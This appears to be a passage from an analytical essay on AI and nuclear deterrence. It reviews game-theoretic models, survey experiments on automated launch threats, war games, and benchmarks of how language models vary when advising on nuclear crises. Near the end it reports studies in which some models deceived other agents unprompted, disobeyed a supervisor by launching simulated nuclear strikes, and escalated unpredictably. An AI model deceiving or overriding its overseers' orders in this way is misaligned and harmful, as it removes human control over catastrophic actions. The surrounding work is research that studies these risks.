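Suppose Northland's payoff is −100 from a nuclear war, −10 from giving up Midland, and 0 from peace. The formula then gives the chance that Northland strikes in each situation. Southland's payoffs are the same as before.

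| λ | Strike after an invasion (p) | Strike without one (q) | (p − q)L | (1 − p)G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | 14.2% | 11.9% | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 28.9% | 26.9% | 2.0 | 7.1 |

Deterrence works only if the fourth column is at least as large as the fifth, but it is smaller at every level of noise, including those not shown. Noise makes Northland more likely to fight for Midland, as brinkmanship theory suggests. But it increases the chance of an unprovoked strike almost as much, because fighting is a terrible choice in both situations.

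The result changes if the president has tied her hands. Suppose she has staked so much on Midland that giving it up would lower her payoff by 60 instead of 10. If she never made mistakes, she would still back down, since a war would lower it by 100. But with λ at 0.02, the chance that she fights after an invasion is 31 percent, while the chance of an unprovoked strike stays at about 12 percent. Southland now stays out. Randomness makes an otherwise unbelievable threat work because the president has a much stronger reason to fight after an invasion than without one.

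A language model fits this theory less well than the similar formulas suggest. Its scores come from training on text and on people's judgements of its answers, and they don't measure what Northland would gain or lose, so disastrous recommendations won't necessarily be rare. A change of wording can also alter the scores even when the payoffs stay the same, and Southland has no reliable way to learn how often the model errs. Developers could make the theory fit better by training a model to avoid damaging mistakes, but they would have to check that it did so in situations it hadn't seen before.

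To find out whether such a model helped deterrence, Northland would have to test it on matched crisis files, some in which Southland invades and some in which it stays out or withdraws. Running the model repeatedly on a single file would show how consistent its advice is, but not how much that advice depends on what Southland does. A model could give the same answer on 95 percent of runs and still recommend a strike as often after a withdrawal as after an invasion.

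## How people respond to threats made by machines

Tests of Northland's model could show how often it recommends a strike, but Southland's leaders will act on their beliefs about the model, which may be wrong. There is little historical evidence to draw on, because states have not used automated launch systems to coerce one another. Researchers have instead asked ordinary citizens, legislators and security professionals how they would respond in hypothetical crises.

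### A threat from Putin or from a computer

The most direct evidence comes from survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI will launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order.

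In this case, the invader makes the threat, as if Southland had taken the Midland port and warned Northland not to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz say the threat could count as deterrence, because it is meant to stop NATO from acting, or as compellence, because it is meant to make NATO abandon its promise to defend Estonia. They expect automation to help with both.

Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also estimated how likely Russia was to use one by mistake even if NATO held back. These estimates correspond to p and q in the model of Southland's choice, where p is the chance of punishment after an attack and q is the chance of punishment without one. Respondents also said how far they would support Britain in crossing the line, which measured whether the threat worked.

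The design changed over the course of three surveys. In the first, respondents read an explicit statement that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second survey omitted this statement because real automated systems might include an override, so it could have exaggerated the contrast. The third used the second survey's wording with members of the British parliament. Because only 117 MPs took part, each read both the Putin and computer versions, in random order, whereas members of the public read only one.

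| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 members of the UK public | About 1,060 members of the UK public | 117 MPs |
| Names the final decision-maker | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
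| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

### What the public made of it

The first survey supports the idea that a computer can commit a leader to carrying out a threat. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points, and the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

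Automation still seemed to make the threat more believable when the second survey dropped the sentence about who decides. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report an effect of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people, which matches the size of that survey. The effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The surveys therefore provide consistent evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the public, and weaker evidence that it makes people give in.

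*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows how much the threat's wording mattered. All respondents first read a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and 35 percent then thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After they read an explicit threat, with or without automation, that rose to 56 percent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. A leader can therefore get part of the benefit of an automated threat by making an explicit one and keeping control of his weapons.

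Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made respondents see the country as more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to strengthen these reactions, but it made no significant difference. They suggest that opinions were already so strong after any nuclear threat that they could not get much stronger.

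The increase in expected accidents matters more for deterrence. In Study 1, the perceived chance of a nuclear strike after crossing the line (p) rose by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of one after holding back (q) rose by slightly more than 13. With the payoffs used earlier for Southland, a gain of 10 from crossing the line without being struck and a loss of 100 from a nuclear strike, the two increases almost cancel out. A respondent who followed the model's reasoning would have had almost no new reason to give in.

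Yet on average respondents became more opposed to crossing the line. They may have thought mainly about what would happen if NATO acted, since that is what a threat describes. Or they may have thought that Russia's sensors would be more likely to make a mistake with NATO aircraft flying nearby. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage people to back down, but this makes sense only if backing down makes an accident less likely.

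### Why MPs backed down from a threat they found no more believable

The MPs' answers followed a different pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 percent when a computer did. Automation didn't significantly change their estimate of accidental use either, which was 26.3 percent with Putin in control and 28.2 percent with the computer. But the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

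This is a problem for the theory that automation makes people give in by making the threat more believable. The first public survey already contained a hint of this problem. A statistical analysis in *Out of the Loop* estimates that greater credibility accounts for just over a quarter of automation's effect on support for crossing the line, so much of the effect must have come from something else.

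One of the two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and people can't reason with a computer as they can with a person. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the loss from being wrong could be infinite. An MP might likewise accept the limited loss of backing down over Estonia to avoid a nuclear war, where the losses might have no limit.

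Uncertainty alone isn't enough for this explanation, which also requires MPs to dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose one MP is sure that the chance of a nuclear strike is 39 percent, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent. Both expect the same risk on average, so if they only weigh costs by their probabilities, they should make the same choice. Many people do dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion and Daniel Ellsberg described in a 1961 paper. But the survey asked for a single percentage, so the answers can't show whether MPs felt less sure about the computer. Asking them for a range would have been a more direct test.

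The comparison with Pascal is also weak because, if a computer might launch by mistake, holding back risks nuclear war too. The MPs put that risk at more than one in four. If both choices risk an unlimited loss, there is no clear reason to prefer either. The difference between the MPs' estimates of the risk under each choice is what should matter, and it was about 12 percentage points with Putin in control and 11 with the computer.

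The other explanation is that MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to defend if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. But in Study 2, which put the MPs' survey wording to the British public, automation didn't significantly reduce support for crossing the line, so it would have given MPs only limited political cover. MPs might still have expected the public to be more forgiving than it was. Researchers could test the political cover explanation by telling half the MPs that the government's decision would remain secret.

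The nine-point difference may also be partly an accident of sampling or scoring. Among 117 people, it is a net change of ten or eleven. It comes from reducing a seven-point scale to whether an MP supported crossing the line. Automation has a statistically significant effect with either scoring, but the size of that effect relative to explicitness depends on which is used. On the full scale, automation moved the average answer by only 0.18 points, while replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat moved it by 0.39. On the reduced scale, automation accounts for about nine percentage points and explicitness for about four.

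Each MP read both versions, so some may have guessed the survey's purpose and tried to give the expected answer. That seems unlikely to explain the result, because an MP who wanted to please the researchers would presumably also have rated the automated threat as more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz generally expect politicians to react to experiments much as the public does. They cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 comparisons between the two groups, in which nearly 90 percent of the effects didn't differ in size. But the MPs' answers differed from the public's on the credibility of a machine's threat, and leaders responding to a nuclear threat probably resemble the MPs more than the public. Still, MPs are seldom nuclear specialists, and a real cabinet would get military advice and argue for days before deciding.

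### When experienced players don't know what the machine can do

If uncertainty about a machine makes people cautious, it should do so in other crises too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a relevant experiment, although it wasn't designed to explain the MPs' answers. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security played a fictional crisis much like the one over the Midland port. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group's intelligence report described how far Purple State used AI, while the other group knew that Purple State had AI but not how it was used. Both groups faced the same series of increasingly aggressive moves by Purple State.

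In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military action. The overall level of pressure did not differ significantly between players who knew about Purple State's AI and players who didn't. But those who knew chose the mildest signals ten times, against four times for the others, because they expected Purple State's systems to notice these signals. Players who didn't know were probing to find out what Purple State could do, and 60 percent of their choices were in the middle of the scale, compared with 36 percent in the other group. They also wanted more diplomatic contact, so their uncertainty did not simply make them hostile.

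In the last round, Purple State struck airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. Both groups saw a similar risk of nuclear escalation. Players who knew about the AI recommended limited strikes and tried to leave Purple State a way out. Those who didn't know recommended significantly harder conventional strikes and argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate".

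Uncertainty about a rival's machine did not make these players back down. They may have responded differently from the MPs because Purple State had already attacked Green State and no player had read that a computer would automatically launch a nuclear weapon. The result could also be due to chance. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups and found a significant difference in one. If the comparisons were independent and AI made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance of finding at least one significant difference.

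A government that announces an automated launch system may frighten its enemy, but it also reveals a target for the enemy to attack. *Out of the Loop* cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

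### A confirmed machine with a known trigger

The British respondents didn't have to judge whether Putin's machine was on, so the surveys measured the effect of a machine that people believe is on. If respondents had thought there was only a 30 percent chance that the computer was in control, and had weighted their judgments of the computer's threat and Putin's own threat accordingly, the 12.3-point increase in credibility would have been about 3.7 points. Schwartz and Horowitz didn't vary the perceived chance of computer control, and they suggest further research on the role of uncertainty.

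Respondents also knew what would trigger the machine, because it followed a fixed rule. If Putin had instead left the decision to a language model, they might have feared it more, but they would have had less reason to think restraint would keep them safe. The public already expected more accidents from a machine with a clear rule, and might expect even more from a language model.

None of the three surveys included such a system, or one that advised Putin but left the launch decision to him. Their results apply most directly to a doomsday machine with a published trigger, and much less to the decision-support systems that armed forces are known to use.

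### Reactions to AI that makes no threat

AI may also change how officials behave in a crisis even when nobody has used it to make a threat. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) examined how AI affects military decisions, a subject they considered largely neglected. In a talk at the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg described survey experiments in which AI use by both friendly and rival forces significantly affected the crisis decisions of American national security practitioners. He concluded that AI can change how leaders perceive a rival.

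Such an effect could help or harm deterrence, depending on its direction. Suppose one of Northland's autonomous drones sinks a Southland patrol boat by mistake. The accident would be easier to contain if Southland's leaders were more forgiving of a software fault than of an attack ordered by an officer, but harder if they blamed Northland's leaders for choosing to use such a weapon.

Using AI itself could also help or hurt Northland. If its officials were wary of intelligence analysed by software, they would be slower to act on a false alarm, but also slower to carry out their threat after a real invasion. Southland would then have less reason to fear invading. The study appeared just before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, and officials who now use such tools every day may trust them more.

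### Machines as signals in a war game

A survey records a single reaction from each person, whereas a war game lets the other side respond. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of the game.

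Early in a wargame reported by RAND, the United States and Japan held naval exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. RAND reports that players used such settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. China's players only watched, and they may have been deterred or may not have cared. Missile defences fire only at incoming weapons, so the setting committed the allies to defending their ships but not to punishing China for anything else.

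China's AI then recommended that a single destroyer blockade a single Japanese port. The move bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. Of all the evidence in these studies, this episode comes closest to showing how people respond to an unpredictable agent's threat. The move didn't frighten the Americans, because they couldn't tell what China wanted or what it would do next. A threat has to be understood before it can deter, so a machine's choice may surprise people without intimidating them.

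China next began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, and the fleets withdrew. When the game ended, the American players were considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

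Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The sequence of moves suggests that the absence of crews on some targets contributed too. Destroying an empty ship or aircraft seemed less serious than killing its crew, so China could keep raising the pressure until the allies hit something with people on board.

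RAND thought the risk of escalation in its wargame was lowest when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the allied side. It was highest when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to the consequences, as on China's side. But the allies' more cautious arrangement left them reacting to China's moves, and China ended the game by declaring victory. One game can't show that the arrangement caused this outcome, since different players might have chosen differently and there was no matching game without AI.

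The game also suggests that Northland may signal less resolve by sending machines to Midland than by sending soldiers. RAND found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, although an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. Southland's leaders know that killing Northland's soldiers in the port would pressure its president to respond. If only drones guard the port, Southland can destroy them first and see how she responds.

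## How often models change their answer to the same crisis

The British respondents read about a computer that followed a fixed rule, but a language model may give an officer different advice if he asks the same question again. Northland's staff need to know how much the advice varies before they rely on it, and Southland's analysts before they try to predict it. Researchers have measured the variation by giving a model the same simulated crisis many times.

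### Free-text advice in a Taiwan crisis

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) described a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait to five models and asked what the American president should do. The models, all now obsolete, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list, which is closer to how a staff would use a model but makes the answers harder to compare.

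To compare the answers, the researchers used BERTScore, which represents each word of a text as a list of numbers reflecting its context and finds the closest match in the other text. They subtracted the similarity score from 1, so that identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores, they had a model alter ordinary answers in known ways. The average score was 0.08 for swapping in synonyms, 0.17 for rearranging sentences, and 0.37 for changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

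At temperature 1, all five models' answers varied far more than rephrasing alone could explain. GPT-4's varied the most. In one answer, it recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. In another, it recommended a closed session of the Security Council and a hotline to Beijing, but also spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the fleet and letting crews use non-lethal force. This pair of answers scored 0.73.

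A high score doesn't show that one answer was more aggressive than the other. Both of GPT-4's answers combined diplomacy with stronger defences, and neither called for an attack. The score might also miss a major difference, since changing "hold fire" to "open fire" alters only one word in a long memo.

Lowering the temperature made the OpenAI models more consistent, but their answers still differed in substance at 0.2. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The advice varied about as much across these versions as it did with a single prompt at temperature 0.2, except that GPT-4 varied less. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling. Their detailed results support this mainly for prompts that also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country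 making the decision, where different advice might be reasonable.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave models a fixed set of options to avoid the problem of comparing texts. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern how far to escalate a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and additional sentences. They gave every prompt to eight models five times at temperature 1, which produced about 380,000 responses.

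In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The table gives the results for all the escalation prompts, with nuclear threats and nuclear use both counted as nuclear options.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options | Krippendorff's alpha | Responses choosing a nuclear option |
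|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 0.70 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 0.46 | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% | 0.66 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 0.78 | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 0.57 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 0.68 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 0.62 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 0.65 | 16% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | – | – |

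Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When Jensen and colleagues calculated alpha for escalation, they counted threatening a kind of force and using it as the same response.

On average, models gave the same answer in all five runs on 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 85 percent of the time would produce about the same figure. Some of the differences were minor, but on 24 percent of prompts the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. On 11 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in one run and no escalation in another. Answers were more consistent on arms control, where they matched in all five runs on 65 percent of prompts. On acquiring nuclear weapons, they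 matched on 99 percent, because every model nearly always advised against it.

Almost all of the nuclear choices were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its escalation responses, and Claude never did. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how reliably a model advises a state to make a nuclear threat, and provides much less evidence about whether it would advise carrying one out. If Northland's staff relied on a single run, Northland's decision to threaten nuclear war over Midland could depend on which run they saw. Southland would then learn less about the president's resolve from the threat. The benchmark also doesn't compare matched cases in which an enemy attacks or holds back, so it can't show whether a model's advice would reward restraint.

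GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and were also the least consistent. For 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, at least one other run of the same prompt gave a non-nuclear answer. But Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use more often than any other, so a model that answers consistently isn't necessarily cautious.

### What the 43 percent includes

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options before every run. This keeps a preference for the first option, for example, from distorting the overall results, but the five runs therefore didn't use the same prompt, and some of the disagreement between them may come from the order of the options rather than from sampling. The effect of order was clearest in the arms control questions, which have only two options. Llama picked whichever came second 65 percent of the time. If position determined some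 of its answers and had no influence on the rest, it determined about 30 percent of them.

In the escalation questions, each model chose each of the five positions between 16.5 and 22.7 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected if order made no difference. This suggests that order had little effect but doesn't rule one out, because order could favour the first option on one prompt and the last on another. The team could separate the effect of order from other variation by repeating some prompts with the order fixed. Models might give the same answer more often in such a test.

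Testing a model only a few times could also make it look steadier than it is. If a model has a 10 percent chance of recommending a strike, there is a 59 percent chance that it won't recommend one in any of five runs. So an officer who gets the same advice five times can't be sure of getting it a sixth time.

The fixed options may also exaggerate disagreement. In a smaller test, the team added "None of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. When they did, they usually proposed a combination of measures, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A model that favours such a combination but has to pick one part of it might choose diplomacy in one run and pressure in the next.

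Jensen and colleagues didn't put the questions to human experts, because experts disagree so much that the team would have needed answers from a wide range of them. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether a model that repeats its answer on 43 percent of prompts is less consistent than the officers it advises. The comparison would be difficult because people remember their first answers, so researchers would have to wait several weeks or disguise the question.

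Newer models have replaced all eight, and there are no comparable results for their successors on nuclear questions. The closest evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on web research and customer service. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero for the models that allow it. Even the newest models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years despite large gains in ability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. These tasks are very different from nuclear strategy, but the results give little reason to expect that a more capable model will automatically give steadier advice.

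### Which country the model is advising

The models' advice varied greatly with the country they were advising. The eight models together chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. The rate was 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent for Russia and France, 14 percent for Britain, 12 percent for China, and 11 percent for India and Israel. GLM's rate rose from 13 percent for the United States to 55 percent for North Korea. Claude's rate varied much less and was highest for Pakistan, at 16 percent.

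These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than errors. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, which could explain why a model recommends more nuclear threats for Pakistan. In the "None of the above" test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An adversary could more easily anticipate advice that follows a state's published doctrine. But Jensen and colleagues can't tell whether doctrine, training data or something else caused the differences.

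The pattern also differs from the one that much of the same team found a year earlier. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on broader foreign policy questions. Those models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States has the lowest rate and Russia's is higher than Britain's. Both the questions and the models changed, so Southland couldn't safely use results from one benchmark to predict how Northland's current model would answer a different kind of question.

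Jensen and colleagues also tested framing by adding two sentences to some escalation prompts, one saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the two sentences increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, the share changed significantly only for DeepSeek, by 5.4 points.

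Even the largest of these effects is much smaller than the gap between North Korea and the United States. The added sentences also contain new information, so the comparisons don't test wording alone. An adviser who learns that a state may not survive has some reason to recommend a stronger threat.

### Taking a vote

Northland doesn't have to act on a single run. Its staff can ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method that *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) describes as simple majority voting. Suppose the model either recommends a strike or doesn't, and that it has a probability *p* of recommending one on each run. The chance that at least three of five independent runs recommend a strike is

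10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance of "strike" on one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Voting, in which the model is run several times and the majority answer is used, makes the model's more common answer even more common. This could help deterrence if the model usually distinguishes between an attack and restraint. Suppose Northland always follows its model, which recommends a strike in 60 percent of runs after Southland invades and in 20 percent when Southland stays out. With a vote of five runs, those figures become 68 and 6 percent. Invading then raises Southland's risk of being struck by 62 percentage points instead of 40, so the threat is more credible, and the assurance that Southland won't be struck if it stays out is much stronger.

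But voting would weaken a threat that relies on a small chance of disaster. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 15 percent of runs after an invasion and never does so otherwise. If Southland gains 10 from an unpunished invasion and loses 100 from a strike, as in the earlier example, that risk is enough to deter it. Taking a majority vote across five runs reduces the chance of a strike to under 3 percent, and Southland invades. A government that wanted to make this kind of threat would do better to use a single run.

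The model's owner partly controls the randomness an adversary faces by setting the temperature and the number of runs. Southland might know exactly which model Northland uses and still misjudge its behaviour because it doesn't know whether Northland's staff take a majority vote across several runs.

Voting across runs can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as one caused by a false report in the file they all read. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off, using almost 75,000 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be the same when reasoning was on. Officers should therefore be careful about treating agreement among five runs as confirmation.

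Voting may also fail when each decision affects the next. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a simulated supply chain, ordering stock every week for 25 weeks. Customer demand was the same in every run, but the agents' orders varied widely, and small early differences grew as they affected later stocks and backlogs. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 samples for each order didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues concluded that the agents lacked a sound policy, so further samples repeated the same poor reasoning. More training and firm limits on what the agents could order worked better. A crisis also develops in steps, and an early decision to mobilise changes every report that Northland's model reads afterwards.

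### Equivalent wording, different advice

Repeating a prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording, because every run uses the same words. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately from the variation between runs in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They asked seven models for advice on decisions about health, money, careers and consumer rights, and described the same odds in two ways, such as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

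At temperature zero, the change of wording altered the answer in 32 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1 percent of cases switched directly between yes and no. In a further test with three of the models, repeated runs of an identical prompt gave different answers about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 34 percent for runs with equivalent wordings. Rewording had a relatively larger effect here than in Shrivastava and colleagues' test, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues chose a contrast that is known to sway people.

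An intelligence officer could easily introduce the same contrast by reporting either a 70 percent chance that Southland will withdraw or a 30 percent chance that it will not. If the model gives different advice for the two reports, a vote will produce a different answer for each.

Zhang and colleagues reduced disagreement to about 7 percent, no more than between repeated runs, by rewriting each prompt to state both probabilities in a standard form. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced it only to 23 percent. Northland could adopt a standard form for probabilities, but it would be harder to standardise everything else in an intelligence report, such as whether troops are "massing" or "assembling". Its staff could also give the model several rewordings and use its most common answer, a method called prompt ensembling, but they would have to think of the rewordings that affect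 the answer.

The language of the prompt can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a board game in which only the player's own side has nuclear weapons and launching them guarantees victory. Each model answered each version 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt produced 37 percent. The instruction to reason in English also made the model more consistent. Five runs would all agree on whether to launch only about 9 percent of the time at a 40 percent launch rate, but about 70 percent of the time at a 93 percent rate.

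Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and scenario. Touchent had presented the decision as a game, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and ruled out retaliation. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, so its answers were very consistent within each study even though the two studies had opposite results. Northland could run its model a thousand times on one crisis file and still not know what the model would recommend in a different situation.

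## How models make and answer threats in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play opposing governments over many turns to study what a model would advise after its first threat had failed, and how it would answer a threat from the other side. A single question about a crisis shows only what the model would advise at one moment.

### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead an imaginary country with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the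 models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention that they were in a simulation.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, all now obsolete. All five escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their forces in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They sometimes justified violence as deterrence or as a necessary first strike. GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and least predictable. It was also the only one whose developers hadn't trained it on people's judgements of its answers, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The researchers warned that their prompts had probably affected the results, which therefore don't show how such systems would behave in general.

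The games had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and had them advise an American president. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels were crowding around a US carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams next recommended a response to China, which wanted to escalate in some versions of the game and to keep things as they were in others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating a discussion among six players.

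For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed moderate differences. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

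The experts and all three models responded differently depending on whether China was escalating, which is encouraging for deterrence. But the second move began from the same position whatever the players had done in the first, so no player faced the consequences of a threat.

Newer models did not clearly behave better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models. Some of them deceived others without being told to or disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

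### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed the tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* so that models' earlier threats would have consequences later in the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had a much larger army. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

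The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a plot to overthrow a government. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned of the other's announcement only on the following turn, so an announcement couldn't warn the opponent about the action it accompanied. Announcements still mattered because they affected a model's reputation, and because models could add threats about later actions.

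The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a value that the models didn't see:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
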